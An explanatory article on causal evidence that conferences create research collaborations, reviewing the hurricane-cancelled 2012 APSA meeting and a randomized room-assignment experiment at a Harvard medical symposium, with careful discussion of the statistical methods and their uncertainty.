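# Causal evidence that scientific conferences create collaborations and career opportunities

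## Why comparing attendees with non-attendees is not enough

Scientific conferences, where researchers present their work and talk to others in their field, are usually justified partly by the contacts people make there. A researcher who meets someone with a useful skill can end up with a joint paper, a grant or a job. Conferences cost a great deal of money in total, and *Temporary Colocation and Collaborative Discovery* (Chai and Freeman, 2019) cites a figure of about 25,000 professional research conferences a year in the United States alone. People working on or entering AI safety also go to conferences in the hope of finding collaborators, jobs and funding.

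Suppose Ana and Ben talk at a poster session in June and publish a paper together two years later. Whether the conference caused the paper depends on what would have happened to them without it, which researchers call the counterfactual. They might never have heard of each other, or a former supervisor might have introduced them in September. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so researchers have to estimate it from the experience of other people or other pairs of people. People who stayed at home are usually a poor comparison because they differed from the attendees before the conference began. This problem is called selection, and it arises both in who attends and in who talks to whom.

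### Who attends

Chai and Freeman studied the Gordon Research Conferences, week-long meetings in the natural sciences with roughly 80 to 150 participants each. Researchers apply for a place and a committee chooses among them. The committee may favour productive people, who would have found collaborators anyway, and some researchers apply because they are looking for a collaborator. Chai and Freeman matched attendees with non-attendees who had similar publication records, but those records do not show who was looking for a collaborator. They had first hoped to compare attendees with people who were accepted but did not come, but privacy restrictions on the data prevented this.

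In *Static and Dynamic Aspects of Scientific Collaboration Networks*, Staudt, Schumm and colleagues (2013) compared people who attended the Dagstuhl Seminars, invitation-only computer science meetings in Germany, with people who were invited but did not attend. After the seminars, attendees did more of their joint publishing within their own group than absentees did. The same gap existed beforehand, so a comparison of only the later years would have wrongly credited the seminars with existing ties. A simple before-and-after comparison would have wrongly suggested that the seminars reduced collaboration. Among both attendees and absentees, collaboration tended to rise until the seminar and then fall slightly, possibly because people are invited when they are most active. Staudt and colleagues found no visible effect of the seminars, but their measures describe whole groups and could easily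 have missed a few extra partnerships per seminar.

### Who talks to whom

Comparing attendees only with each other does not remove the problem, because people at a meeting also choose whom they talk to. In *Do people mix at mixers?*, Ingram and Morris (2007) used electronic tags to track nearly 100 guests at a networking party for business executives. The average guest was already friendly with about a third of the others, and 95% said beforehand that their main goal was to form new ties. Yet at any given moment, two guests with a strong friendship were about 3.2 times as likely to start talking as two with no earlier relationship. If two such friends talked at the party and later founded a company, that would be poor evidence that the conversation led to the company.

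In *Building connections*, Génois, Zens and colleagues (2019) used sensors to record who stood face to face with whom at two computational social science conferences in Cologne. Professors had contact with fewer people than other participants, although they stayed just as long. People who shared a language or a country tended to meet somewhat more. Fewer than half of the first day's contacts recurred on the second. The analysis assumed that no participants knew each other beforehand. Génois and colleagues acknowledge that this is far from true, and suggest that people from the same country may already have known each other.

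The evidence on demographic sorting is mixed. Neither the party nor the Cologne conferences showed a consistent preference for one's own gender, but *Who Talks to Whom?*, a study presented in August 2026, found strong segregation by race, gender and age in 7,500 photographs of informal groups at academic conferences. Either way, people's reasons for choosing their conversations can also affect later papers, so a link between minutes of conversation and later papers mixes the effect of talking with the effect of those reasons. Organisers can reduce this problem by deciding who meets whom, and *Catalyzing collaborations* (2021) studies conferences where they did so.

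### The steps from attending to a career

Several steps separate a conference from any lasting benefit. A person attends, meets someone, starts joint work with them and finishes it. Then other researchers cite the result, or an employer hires one of the two partly because of it. Studies of collaboration, meaning joint work between two people, measure it at different steps. In *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*, Boudreau, Brady and colleagues randomly assigned scientists at a Harvard symposium to rooms and counted shared grant applications a few weeks later, but did not follow the pairs to publication. Other studies count published papers and so miss projects that never reached publication.

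An effect at one step does not prove an effect at the next. Suppose a speed-meeting session raises the number of new people each participant talks to from five to ten. If the extra five have unrelated interests, no additional projects will follow. If projects do follow, they may still fail for lack of money or time. Boudreau and colleagues make a related distinction between forming a collaboration, which requires finding the right partner, and carrying it out, which requires coordinating work. With cheap travel and online tools, people may coordinate fairly well but still depend on meeting in person to find partners.

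An effect late in the chain does not prove that the earlier steps happened. A paper might gain citations because people heard the talk, even if no one started joint work.

### Four ways to find a fair comparison

With random assignment, chance decides who gets the treatment, so the groups differ only by luck. Suppose a workshop organiser draws lots to seat 200 people in two dining rooms. Pairs in the same room are the treated group, and pairs in different rooms show what would have happened otherwise. Old friends are no more likely than strangers to share a room. The comparison estimates the effect of sharing a room among people who attended the workshop, but not the effect of attending, because everyone attended.

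A natural experiment is an outside event that decides who is exposed to something for reasons unrelated to the outcome. *Experimenting with Networks* (2025) describes it as nature standing in for the randomisation a researcher would like to do, often on a scale no researcher could manage. For example, a burst pipe might close a summer school the night before it opens, when the students have already applied and won places. A real example is the hurricane that forced the cancellation of a large political science meeting in 2012, which Campos, Leon and McQuillin used in *Lost in the Storm*. Because nobody designs the event, it can also change other things that affect the outcome. If the burst pipe also cancelled job interviews at the school, the researcher would have to work out whether any harm came from losing the school or losing the interviews.

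Difference-in-differences compares the change over time in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one. Say that in earlier years 10% of students at the summer school later wrote a paper with a classmate, against 8% at a similar school elsewhere. For the year of the burst pipe the figures are 7% and 9%. The first school fell by 3 percentage points (the plain difference between two percentages) and the second rose by 1, so the estimated effect of the closure is

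(7 − 10) − (9 − 8) = −4 percentage points.

The second school's rise is used to estimate the effect of whatever else changed that year. The calculation depends on the assumption that both schools would have changed by the same amount if the pipe had not failed. Similar changes in earlier years make that assumption more plausible but don't prove it.

An instrumental variable is a source of chance variation in an exposure, such as conference attendance, that researchers use to estimate the exposure's effect. Suppose a conference raffles travel vouchers. Among winners, 70% attend and 12% later start a joint project, compared with 40% and 9% among losers. Winning a voucher therefore raises attendance by 30 percentage points and the chance of starting a project by 3. If vouchers affect projects only by getting people to the conference, attending raises the chance of a project by 3 ÷ 0.30, or 10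 percentage points, among people who would attend only if they won a voucher. The method would not work if the voucher came with a mentor, because the mentor could also lead to projects.

Good instruments are hard to find when attendance isn't decided by a raffle. Chai and Freeman's instruments for attendance were distance to the venue, career stage and the similarity of a researcher's profile to that of the average attendee. Career stage is a doubtful choice, since experience can affect how people collaborate whether or not they attend. For researchers with no earlier collaborators at the meeting, using the instruments reduced the estimated effect on collaboration with other attendees from about 10.5-fold to 9.4%.

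### Pairs, percentages and small numbers

Most of these studies count pairs, meaning any two participants who could work together. Each of *n* participants can pair with *n* − 1 others, which counts every pair twice, so there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. A conference of 400 people has 400 × 399 / 2 = 79,800 pairs, almost none of which will ever collaborate.

The baseline rate, which is how often the outcome occurs without the treatment, is therefore tiny. Among the scientists whom Boudreau and colleagues placed in different rooms, 0.16% of pairs applied for a grant together. Any two members of the Harvard medical faculty have a 0.06% chance of publishing together in a given year. For the political scientists' 2009 meeting, Campos and colleagues put the rate of later collaboration at about six pairs in 100,000. Groups of three rarely collaborate either. Across four small conferences, *Higher-order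 interactions at scientific conferences influence team formation* (2026) counted 52 groups that collaborated and 113,908 that could have but did not, a rate of about 0.05%.

Large percentage effects can therefore mean very few additional collaborations. At six pairs in 100,000, a 400-person conference would yield about five collaborations, and doubling the rate would add about five more. That is a 100% increase, but a rise of only 0.006 percentage points, from 0.006% to 0.012%. Readers need the baseline rate and the number of pairs to interpret either figure.

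Rates per pair also shrink as meetings grow, because each person has time for only a limited number of partners. If everyone at a 100-person meeting found exactly one, about 1% of pairs would collaborate. If everyone at a 4,000-person meeting did the same, the rate would be 0.025%. Large events look less alarming when we count people instead of pairs. Across the eight political science meetings that Campos and colleagues studied, about 16% of participants later wrote a paper with someone else on the programme.

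One sociable participant belongs to 399 of the 79,800 pairs, so the pairs are also not independent pieces of evidence. Careful studies use wider margins of error to account for this.

### Why meeting might matter, and what it might replace

The main theory of how conferences could change who works together is that they reduce search costs, the time and effort of finding a suitable partner and learning enough to judge them. Boudreau and colleagues list what a scientist would want to know about a potential partner: whether their skills are complementary, what the partner is interested in now, what equipment and staff they have, when they are free and whether the two would get on. A scientist can learn some of this from a publication list, but often years late. A conference puts many potential partners in one building, where a ten-minute conversation takes little effort.

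If search costs keep scientists from finding their best partners, making it easier to talk should produce collaborations that would not otherwise have formed. It should have no effect if they already know who those partners are. Chai and Freeman expected junior researchers to benefit most, since other people know least about them. The professors who mixed less in Cologne fit that account, though proximity sensors can't show why they mixed less. Even if easier conversation does lead to new collaborations, lower search costs may not be the reason, because talking face to face may also build trust or commitment between people who already had all the information they needed.

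A conference can cause a collaboration without increasing the total number of collaborations. Suppose Ana has time for one joint project a year and, had she stayed at home, would have written a paper with a colleague in her department. Her paper with Ben exists because of the conference, but it displaced the other paper, so her total output has not changed. The conference may still have done some good if Ben is the better match, but the benefit is only the difference in value between the two papers. To detect displacement, researchers have to count joint work with people outside the conference too, as Campos and colleagues did.

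Visits can also substitute for conferences as a way for researchers to meet. *How Visa-Free Policies Fuel International Research Collaboration* (2025), a study of China, found that visa-free entry increased joint research less where academic conferences already gave researchers opportunities to collaborate. The counterfactual for a conference therefore includes the visits its participants would have arranged without it.

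## A political science meeting cancelled by a hurricane

The annual meeting of the American Political Science Association (APSA) is one of the two largest conferences in political science. The 2012 meeting was due to open in New Orleans on Thursday, 30 August. On Monday, as Hurricane Isaac approached, APSA still expected people to arrive in time, although Inside Higher Ed reported that many people were saying on social media that they would stay away. On Tuesday, less than 48 hours before the opening, APSA cancelled the whole meeting. Nearly 5,500 people had registered, according to *Annual Meeting and Exhibit Review* by Brintnall (2012), then APSA's executive director.

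APSA had published the final programme before the storm formed. Campos and colleagues therefore knew who would have taken part and could count how many of them later wrote papers together. The hurricane was unrelated to anyone's interest in finding a co-author, so selection is much less of a problem.

### The comparison with the Midwest meeting

For a comparison group, Campos and colleagues used the annual meeting of the Midwest Political Science Association (MPSA), the other very large conference in the field. Both meetings last four days and have almost the same format. The MPSA meets in April, so its 2012 meeting ended months before the storm, and the cancellation could not have changed who attended. Its participants are somewhat less established, averaging 1.0 publications in the previous five years, compared with 1.7 at APSA. Difference-in-differences accounts for gaps that stay constant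 over time.

The data come from the programmes of both meetings from 2009 to 2012. Campos and colleagues included the 17,467 people listed in panel sessions as authors, chairs or discussants (who comment on the papers). Many were listed for several meetings, so there are 36,956 records, each for one person at one meeting. Pairing people within each of the eight meetings gives about 86 million pairs.

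Campos and colleagues defined a collaboration as a co-authored paper, either a working paper on the online archive Social Science Research Network or an article in one of 155 political science journals or the leading journals of five neighbouring fields. They left out 12,313 pairs who were already presenting a paper together at the meeting in question, because publishing that paper later would not be new work.

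A paper that appears two months after a conference was probably almost finished when the conference began, so they counted working papers posted between one and three years after each meeting. They also counted articles published over two full calendar years, the first of which began between two and three years after the meeting. For the cancelled meeting, this meant working papers from September 2013 to August 2015 and articles from 2015 and 2016.

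These windows miss very fast and very slow collaborations. They also overlap, so a 2015 article by two people on both the 2011 and 2012 programmes counts for both meetings. An article that the storm prevented could therefore be missing from both totals, which would make the estimated effect a little too small.

### The regression, term by term

For each record, the outcome *Y* is 1 if the person later wrote a paper with anyone else on the same programme and 0 if not. The regression splits it into parts:

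*Y* = *α* + *β*₁[APSA and 2012] + *β*₂[APSA] + *θ*(year) + *φ*(person) + *λX* + *ν*

A square bracket equals 1 when the description inside it fits the record and 0 otherwise.

- *α* is the starting level, before any of the other terms.
- *β*₂ is the usual gap between the two meetings. Over the whole period, 17.0% of APSA participants later wrote with another participant, against 14.5% at the Midwest meeting.
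- *θ*(year) is a separate amount for 2010, 2011 and 2012, each relative to 2009. It removes changes that both meetings shared, such as a general rise in co-authorship.
- *φ*(person) is a separate amount for each of the 17,467 people, which economists call a fixed effect. It removes whatever stays constant about a person, such as a taste for working in teams.
- *λX* adjusts for things that change during a career: earlier publications, the number of earlier co-authors, how many of them were at the same meeting, and the size of the person's institution.
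- *ν* is whatever the other terms leave unexplained.
- *β*₁ is the change at APSA in 2012 beyond the usual gap and the general change that year. This is the estimated effect of the cancellation.

Because of the fixed effects, the regression compares each person with themselves. If Ana was on the APSA programme in 2010, 2011 and 2012, it compares her 2012 record with her records for the two earlier years. Someone who appears only once adds nothing to the estimate of *β*₁, because their *φ* accounts fully for their result. The estimated fall after the cancellation is 2.4 percentage points in the regression, compared with 1.6 using simple averages.

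### Fewer papers with other participants

A fall of 2.4 points means that about one person in forty missed out on writing with another participant. Campos and colleagues describe this as a fall of about 16%, relative to the average of 15.6% across all the meetings. They also express the same effect as an increase, calculating that taking part in a conference raises the chance of later writing with another participant by 18%, from 13.2% to 15.6%. Taking their standard errors at face value, the 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 0.7 to 4.1 points.

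If the 2012 meeting had followed the pattern of the other meetings, 624 pairs of people on its programme would have gone on to collaborate. Only 548 did, a shortfall of 76 out of 8.8 million possible pairs. One paper by three participants counts as three pairs, so 76 missing pairs does not mean 76 missing papers. A regression on pairs that adjusts for both people's records implies a loss of about 65 pairs, with a margin of error that only just excludes zero. That margin is probably too narrow, because Campos and colleagues did not account for each person belonging to thousands of pairs when they calculated this estimate.

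They then repeated the main regression for different kinds of co-author, and for "sure participants" only, meaning people who must have planned to attend because they appeared as a sole author, chair or discussant. The table gives the average rate across all eight meetings and the change that followed the cancellation. The margins are 1.96 times the reported standard errors.

| Later paper with a participant who was... | Average, everyone listed | Change in percentage points | Average, sure participants | Change in percentage points |
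|---|---|---|---|---|
| anyone on the programme | 15.6% | −2.4 ± 1.7 | 13.9% | −2.4 ± 2.1 |
| at the same institution | 5.8% | −0.9 ± 1.3 | 5.2% | +0.3 ± 1.5 |
| at a different institution | 12.1% | −2.2 ± 1.6 | 10.6% | −2.7 ± 2.0 |
| in the same session | 1.8% | −0.2 ± 0.8 | 1.8% | +0.1 ± 1.1 |
| in the same theme | 4.9% | −2.5 ± 1.4 | 4.8% | −1.2 ± 1.6 |
| in a different theme | 12.8% | −1.2 ± 1.7 | 11.1% | −1.9 ± 2.1 |
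| an existing co-author | 3.4% | −0.5 ± 1.1 | 2.9% | −0.9 ± 1.3 |
| a new co-author | 14.1% | −1.9 ± 1.6 | 12.6% | −1.6 ± 2.0 |

Campos and colleagues conclude that the meeting mainly brings together people from different institutions who work on closely related topics. The result for institutions holds up fairly well, because collaboration between institutions fell in both samples. Among sure participants it fell by about 25%, while collaboration within institutions hardly changed. The result is also plausible, since colleagues in one department can meet without travelling to a conference. Campos and colleagues found that 29% of the pairs who later published together shared an institution, compared with 0.6% of all pairs.

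The result for themes, the programme's broad subject divisions (such as legislative studies or international security), is less certain. Among everyone listed, the cancellation halved the share who later wrote with someone in their own theme. Among sure participants, the fall was half as large, and the margin of error includes zero. In that group, collaboration fell more across themes than within them.

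The evidence on new co-authors is weaker still. The drop was 1.9 points for new co-authors and 0.5 for existing ones, but existing co-authors were a much smaller group to begin with, so the proportional drops were similar, at about 13% and 15%. In the full sample, only the estimate for new co-authors is distinguishable from zero, but that does not show that the meeting does more for new partnerships than for old ones. Among sure participants, neither estimate is distinguishable from zero.

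With eight outcomes, there is also a fair chance of a false positive. If the cancellation had no effect and the eight tests were independent, at least one would cross the usual 5% threshold with probability 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. This is only a rough guide because the outcomes overlap. The theme result in the full sample would survive a correction for eight tests, but the one for new co-authors would not. Campos and colleagues report no such correction, though they acknowledge that the new-co-author result weakens among sure participants.

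The researchers found no effect for people in the same session, which they call curious, since those people sit in the same room and hear each other's work. They also found none when they looked separately at presenters paired with discussants, chairs and other presenters. In the experiment by Boudreau and colleagues, by contrast, sharing a room clearly mattered. But only 1.8% of participants in the political science study later wrote with someone from their session, and the margin of error is wide enough to include a fall of more than half, so the data are too limited to show that sessions don't matter.

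### Whether other work filled the gap

To check for displacement, Campos and colleagues counted all the articles each person published in the same two-year window, regardless of co-authors. They excluded published versions of the conference paper.

Articles written with someone on the programme fell by 0.024 per person. Articles written with co-authors who were not on it rose by 0.018, which would offset about three quarters of the loss. Total articles per person fell by 0.010. None of these changes is statistically distinguishable from zero. People found about as many new co-authors as before, but fewer of them came from the conference programme.

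That last result is clearest when the comparison excludes people who were on the programmes of both meetings in the same year. Such people have the same total number of articles in both records, so including them can't help show a difference in totals. Among the rest, the number of new co-authors from the programme fell by 0.056 per person (95% margin of about ±0.04), while the number of new co-authors overall stayed roughly level.

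Campos and colleagues say that these figures suggest substitution, which is fair, but the figures do not establish that displacement was complete. The 95% range for total articles runs from a fall of 0.051 per person to a rise of 0.030. Both no change and a fall of about 0.024, the expected result if nothing had replaced the missing conference papers, lie well inside that range. The study is large enough to detect a change in who people write with, but not to tell whether they write fewer articles.

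Delay could produce a similar pattern. Many people on the 2012 programme could meet at the next Midwest or APSA meeting, and a project that began there could be published by the end of 2016. The estimates therefore describe the effect of losing one edition of an annual meeting on people who had other chances to meet. Brintnall reports that some presenters moved their papers to department seminars, regional networks and other conferences, and that APSA set up a clearinghouse to help them. The loss might have been larger without these substitutes.

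### Better journals and wider circles

If people mostly replaced one co-author with another, the conference's value depends on whether the partners they found there were better. Campos and colleagues judged this by the standing of the journals where pairs published. Across the eight meetings, 3,828 pairs published together in the relevant window. Pairs from the cancelled meeting published in journals that ranked about five places lower, on a list of 149, than the other pairs did. Their articles were 9 percentage points less likely to appear in the top quarter of journals by impact factor, a measure of how often other researchers cite a journal's articles.

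The estimate of five places has a 95% margin of error of about 4.5 places, so the true figure could be anywhere from under one place to nearly ten. The estimate also comes from a regression without the fixed effects for each person. Campos and colleagues adjusted for the two authors' earlier publications, earlier co-authors and institutions, but these may not capture everything that helps people publish in good journals. Journal rank is also only a rough measure of a paper's quality.

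Campos and colleagues found clear drops in journal quality for new co-authors and for people at different institutions, but no clear drop for existing co-authors or colleagues. This seems to fit the idea that the conference helps people find partners they could not find at home. However, the differences between the groups are uncertain. When the 2017 working paper tested them directly, a gap at least as large as the one between new and existing co-authors would have arisen by chance about 11% of the time, and a gap at least as large as the one between colleagues and people at different institutions 22% of the time. The contrast between new and existing co-authors also depends on how existing co-authors are defined. In the published version, Campos and colleagues tried also counting pairs who had published together between the conference and the start of the window, since those pairs had probably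 known each other already. The estimated drop was then larger for existing co-authors than for new ones.

A meeting could improve papers by helping people find more suitable co-authors, or by giving people who already work together a chance to talk. Campos and colleagues left both possibilities open in the working paper. For the published version, they added two tests and concluded that better matching was the more likely explanation.

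One of the tests uses the clustering coefficient, which measures how far a person's co-authors also write with each other. For person *i* with *g* co-authors, it is

*C*ᵢ = (pairs of *i*'s co-authors who have written together) ÷ (*g*(*g* − 1)/2).

Suppose Ana has written with Ben, Chloe, Dev and Ema. Her four co-authors make six pairs. Ben, Chloe and Dev have all written with each other, which accounts for three of those pairs, and Ema has written with none of them, so Ana's coefficient is 3/6, or 0.5.

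A fifth co-author would bring the number of pairs among Ana's co-authors to ten. If she meets Farah at a conference and writes with her, and Farah has never worked with any of the others, three of the ten pairs are linked and Ana's coefficient falls to 0.3. If the storm cancels the conference, she might instead write with Gus from her department, who already has papers with Ben and Chloe. Then five of the ten pairs are linked and the coefficient stays at 0.5. A count of co-authors would be five in both cases, but the coefficient shows whether the new one came from outside her existing circle.

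Campos and colleagues calculated a pooled coefficient for the participants of each meeting, before and after the window in which they looked for new papers. It fell in every case:

| Meeting year | Change at APSA | Change at the Midwest meeting |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | −0.047 | −0.025 |
| 2010 | −0.040 | −0.022 |
| 2011 | −0.039 | −0.043 |
| 2012 | −0.030 | −0.031 |

Among the APSA meetings, the fall was smallest for the cancelled 2012 meeting. Campos and colleagues take this as a sign that conferences draw people out of their cliques. But the falls at APSA had been shrinking every year, and the result depends heavily on which earlier years 2012 is compared with. Compared with the 2009 to 2011 average, the APSA coefficient was about 0.014 higher than the Midwest trend would predict. Compared with 2011 alone, the difference is slightly negative, because the Midwest figure also shrank between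 2011 and 2012.

Their regression, which follows individuals and adjusts for each person's starting coefficient, gives more support. The estimated effect of the cancellation is +0.006 in the full sample, which could easily be chance, and +0.021 without the people who were on both programmes, with a 95% margin of about 0.020. The clustering result is therefore suggestive at best. It agrees with the shift away from co-authors on the programme, but the two results are not independent because they come from the same people and papers.

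The other test is whether co-authors improve their papers by talking at the conference. If they do, the cancellation should have done more harm to papers with at least two authors who were sure to attend than to papers with only one. Campos and colleagues found no such difference in the chance of publication or in the journal's impact factor. However, the margin of error for publication was about 8 percentage points either way, and the comparison of journals used just 206 papers, so the test could have missed a moderate benefit. It also covers only papers that people were already presenting, so it can't show whether a first long conversation leads to a new project.

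Better matching is still the more likely of the two explanations, mainly because the cancellation changed who people wrote with. The evidence that discussion did not also help is weak.

### How much one cancelled meeting can show

All these estimates come from a single cancellation, so it is hard to say how uncertain they are. Campos and colleagues clustered their standard errors by person, which allows one person's records to be correlated but treats different people's records as independent. The hurricane affected 4,203 listed people at once, as would anything else peculiar to APSA in 2012. For example, if the organisers had accepted more papers that year from areas where people usually write alone, the number of joint papers might have fallen even without the hurricane, and collecting more names from the same programme would not have revealed the error.

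Meetings change from year to year even without a storm. In the clustering figures above, the drop at the Midwest meeting almost doubled between 2010 and 2011, a bigger change than any at APSA. Standard errors clustered by person don't account for such changes across a whole meeting.

Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich (2025), in *Inference with few treated units*, simulated a comparison between one treated unit and 100 untreated ones when the treatment had no effect. A standard test should have given a false positive 5% of the time, but it gave one 84% of the time, and 15% of the time with five treated units. The rate was so high with one treated unit because the model fits that unit perfectly, so the usual formula treats its natural variation as zero.

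Campos and colleagues have thousands of people in the treated group, so their standard errors do not break down in quite this way. Clustering by meeting, the obvious fix, would make them do so. The methods that Alvarez and colleagues review for a single treated unit estimate natural variation from untreated units or earlier periods, and they usually need many of one or the other. Campos and colleagues have one comparison series and three earlier years.

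A newer test by Lau and Li (2025), in *Cluster-robust inference with a single treated cluster using the t-test*, requires much less data, but still more than this study has. It takes the change in the treated group, subtracts the average change in the control groups, and divides by the spread among the control groups. The test needs at least two control groups, because one has no spread. It also requires an assumption about how much more variable the treated group might be than the controls. Lau and Li note that an earlier test by Hagemann needs at least 14 control groups in one common case. Adding several other annual political science meetings to the data would make such tests possible. The true margin of error around the 2.4 points is probably wider than the reported one, but two series of meetings are too few to calculate how much wider.

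Campos and colleagues checked whether the 2012 participants were unusual in measurable ways. On most measures, including earlier co-authors and publications, they were not. However, the share with no earlier publication was 3 percentage points higher than predicted from the other meetings, compared with an average of 60%. The regression adjusts for each person's own record, and adding the adjustments for changes in people's careers barely changed the main estimate. But it does not fully adjust for who else would have attended. A participant surrounded by more newcomers might have found fewer co-authors even if the meeting had gone ahead.

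A boycott could have changed the programme as well. 1,109 academics had signed a petition against meeting in Louisiana because the state did not recognise same-sex marriages. They argued, according to Inside Higher Ed, that the association should meet only in cities where its members feel safe. The association's LGBT Status Committee backed the petition in its *Statement in Support of the Boycott of the 2012 APSA Annual Meeting*, but accepted that some members might attend for their careers. About half of the petitioners appear in the data, and only 30 of them registered for New Orleans.

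If people stayed off the programme because of the boycott, papers written with them would not count as papers with a participant, and the measured rate would drop for reasons unrelated to the hurricane. Campos and colleagues found no sign that petitioners had gone to the Midwest meeting instead, or that they differed from other participants in measured characteristics. They also found that the average 2012 participant had about as many earlier co-authors on the programme as would be expected from the other meetings, so the boycott does not seem to have removed many established partners, though it might have removed potential ones.

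The programme also does not show which of a paper's coauthors planned to attend. Those who never planned to attend lost nothing through the cancellation, so including them should make the effect look smaller. But leaving out coauthors removes many of the people who like to work in teams. The main result is 2.4 points with or without coauthors, and about 2.2 when Campos and colleagues weight each person by the likelihood that they would have attended.

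The cancellation may also have affected the comparison group. Someone on both programmes in 2012 who lost the chance to find a collaborator in New Orleans might have turned to people they had met at the Midwest meeting in April. That would raise the Midwest figure and exaggerate the effect. But Campos and colleagues still found a fall of 2.8 percentage points, from an average of 10.3%, when they excluded people who were on both programmes in the same year, so such switching does not explain the result.

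The storm also cancelled job interviews. *The Role of Conferences on the Pathway to Academic Impact* (Lopez de Leon and McQuillin, 2020) found that the cancellation made papers scheduled for the meeting less likely to be cited. Either effect could have reduced collaboration, even if missing conversations at the meeting did not. Campos and colleagues reply that damage to careers or reputations would have reduced how much people collaborated overall, and they saw no such drop. Their reply is reasonable but not decisive, because their estimates of total collaboration are imprecise.

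The study appears to have no published replication or critique. There is good evidence that the cancellation reduced joint papers among the people on the programme, because the main estimate changes little across different samples and adjustments. The 2.4-point figure is less certain than the published margin of error implies, and the findings about particular kinds of co-author are even less certain.

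## Random rooms at a medical symposium

Boudreau and colleagues randomly assigned scientists to rooms at a medical symposium in Boston in early 2012. This design avoids the hurricane study's reliance on a single cancelled meeting, because people in different rooms still attend the same event. Scientists who shared a room for 90 minutes were more likely to apply for a grant together, but only 52 pairs in the whole comparison did so. A follow-up covering the next six years found no average increase in joint papers.

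### The room lottery

The symposium was part of a grant competition. Harvard Catalyst, which funds early-stage medical research at Harvard University and its affiliated hospitals, offered up to 15 grants of $50,000 for new medical uses of advanced imaging, such as magnetic resonance and PET scans. These projects need people who understand the scanners and people who understand the diseases, and the two groups often work in different departments. Anyone who wanted to apply had to attend the symposium, which allowed Boudreau and colleagues to decide by lot who would share a room. The experiment had five steps:

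1. Researchers sent in a short description of a medical problem that imaging might help to solve. Harvard Catalyst invited those whose ideas fitted the competition, along with a few imaging experts. The study counts 402 participants.
2. A random draw placed each person on one of three nights (avoiding dates they had ruled out) and in one of four rooms that night. The rooms held between 28 and 43 people.
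3. After a 30-minute introduction for everyone, participants went to their rooms for two poster sessions of 45 minutes each. The posters described each person's question, why it mattered and what the research needed in order to succeed. Half the people stood by their posters while the other half walked round, and then they swapped. During a 15-minute break between the sessions, people from all four rooms could mingle.
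4. Harvard Catalyst then emailed everyone a booklet with the contact details and posters of all the participants from all three nights.
5. Applications were due on 8 March, about five weeks after the symposium. Each one needed at least two applicants, and at least one of them had to have attended.

Everyone received the booklet, so people in different rooms could still read each other's posters. Anyone could also look up a researcher's publications in a public Harvard database. The experiment therefore measures what sharing a room adds to written information about possible partners. Harvard Catalyst told participants that reviewers would not know who was on each team, so nobody had a reason to team up with people from their room to please the reviewers.

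### About eight extra pairs

Boudreau and colleagues compared pairs of people who attended on the same night. Of the 6,702 pairs who shared a room, 19 (0.28%) applied for a grant together, compared with 33 (about 0.17%) of the 19,962 pairs in different rooms. At the lower rate, about 11 of the same-room pairs would have applied together, so sharing a room accounts for about eight of the 19.

The eight extra pairs include at most 16 people, or 4% of the participants. The poster sessions took about 600 hours of participants' time, or 75 hours for each extra pair. People may have gained other things, such as ideas for their own work, and Boudreau and colleagues take no position on whether such events are worth the time. Most applicants found their partners elsewhere, as 148 of the 224 applications included only one person who had attended the symposium.

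In a regression that adjusts for other differences between pairs, sharing a room increased the chance of applying together by an estimated 0.14 percentage points. Pairs from the same hospital were 0.42 points more likely to apply together than pairs from different hospitals, and the gap was the same size for pairs who worked in the same clinical area, such as neurology or oncology. The effect of a 90-minute session was about a third as large as either gap. However, only the rooms were randomly assigned, so the hospital gap may partly reflect shared equipment, managers and existing projects rather than the effect of working near each other. Some of the gap is probably due to proximity, since *Spatial proximity matters*, a study of where researchers work, found that placing them in the same building increased collaboration.

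The gap was much larger, at about 12 points, for pairs who had published together before. But there were only about 40 such pairs, and 46 of the 52 pairs that applied together had never published together. In an initial analysis, reviewers gave similar scores to applications from same-room and different-room pairs.

Boudreau and colleagues found no significant effect of having neighbouring posters or attending on the same night. The political science study also found no effect of sharing a session, perhaps because people in those sessions mostly listened to talks, while people at the symposium had 90 minutes to talk to each other.

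### How uncertain the 75% is

Boudreau and colleagues describe the effect as a 75% increase. That figure comes from dividing the rounded rates, 0.28 by 0.16, while the counts give 71%. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty from so few pairs applying together. If two fewer same-room pairs had done so, the increase would have been 53%.

In the main table, the effect of sharing a room is 0.0012 (that is, 0.12 percentage points), with a standard error of 0.0007. The 95% confidence interval is therefore

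0.0012 ± 1.96 × 0.0007, or about −0.0002 to 0.0026.

Relative to the different-room rate of 0.0016, the interval runs from a fall of 11% to a rise of 161%.

The article gives a narrower interval, from 4% to 112%, which does not fit its table. An interval that excludes zero would make the result significant at the 5% level, but the main table marks all three estimates as significant only at the 10% level. The narrower interval is also centered on 58% instead of 75%. Rounding in the table is too small to explain the discrepancy, so the wider interval is safer to use.

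By chance, same-room pairs were slightly less likely than other pairs to work at the same hospital or to have already published together. Adjusting for such differences raises the estimate from 0.0012 to 0.0014 and moves the lower end of the interval to almost zero. The effect is probably real, since the assignment was random and the adjustments change the estimate little. But its size could be anything from negligible to more than a doubling.

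An economist writing on the World Bank's blog was surprised to see any effect from such a light intervention. The economist had worked on projects to reduce search costs for migrants in the Philippines and job-seekers in Jordan, and had found effects very hard to detect.

The same post raises the problem of displacement between groups, which random assignment doesn't solve. If Ana would have applied with Ben from another room but instead applies with Chloe from her own, the same-room group gains a pair and the different-room group loses one. The gap between the groups widens even though the total number of pairs hasn't changed.

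In the extreme case, every extra same-room pair replaced a different-room pair. Without the sessions, the 52 pairs would then have been spread evenly, with about 13 in the same-room group and 39 in the other. Sharing a room would have moved six pairs into the same-room group and added none overall. Boudreau and colleagues consider competition for partners a very minor issue, because few pairs applied together and people could join as many applications as they liked. But people had only five weeks to write their applications, so time may have limited how many they joined. A new partner from the symposium could also have replaced someone who never attended. The experiment does not show how often either kind of replacement happened.

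### Pairs in the same clinical area

The increase came entirely from pairs in the same clinical area. The counts below are calculated from the percentages Boudreau and colleagues published for each group.

| Type of pair | Applied together, same room | Applied together, different rooms |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 19 of 6,702 (0.28%) | 33 of 19,962 (0.165%) |
| Same clinical area | 11 of about 820 (1.3%) | 9 of about 2,380 (0.38%) |
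| Different clinical areas | 8 of about 5,880 (0.14%) | 24 of about 17,590 (0.14%) |
| Same hospital | 11 of about 1,330 (0.83%) | 21 of about 4,150 (0.51%) |
| Different hospitals | 8 of about 5,380 (0.15%) | 12 of about 15,810 (0.08%) |
| One imaging specialist, one clinician | 9 of about 3,300 (0.27%) | 16 of about 9,760 (0.16%) |

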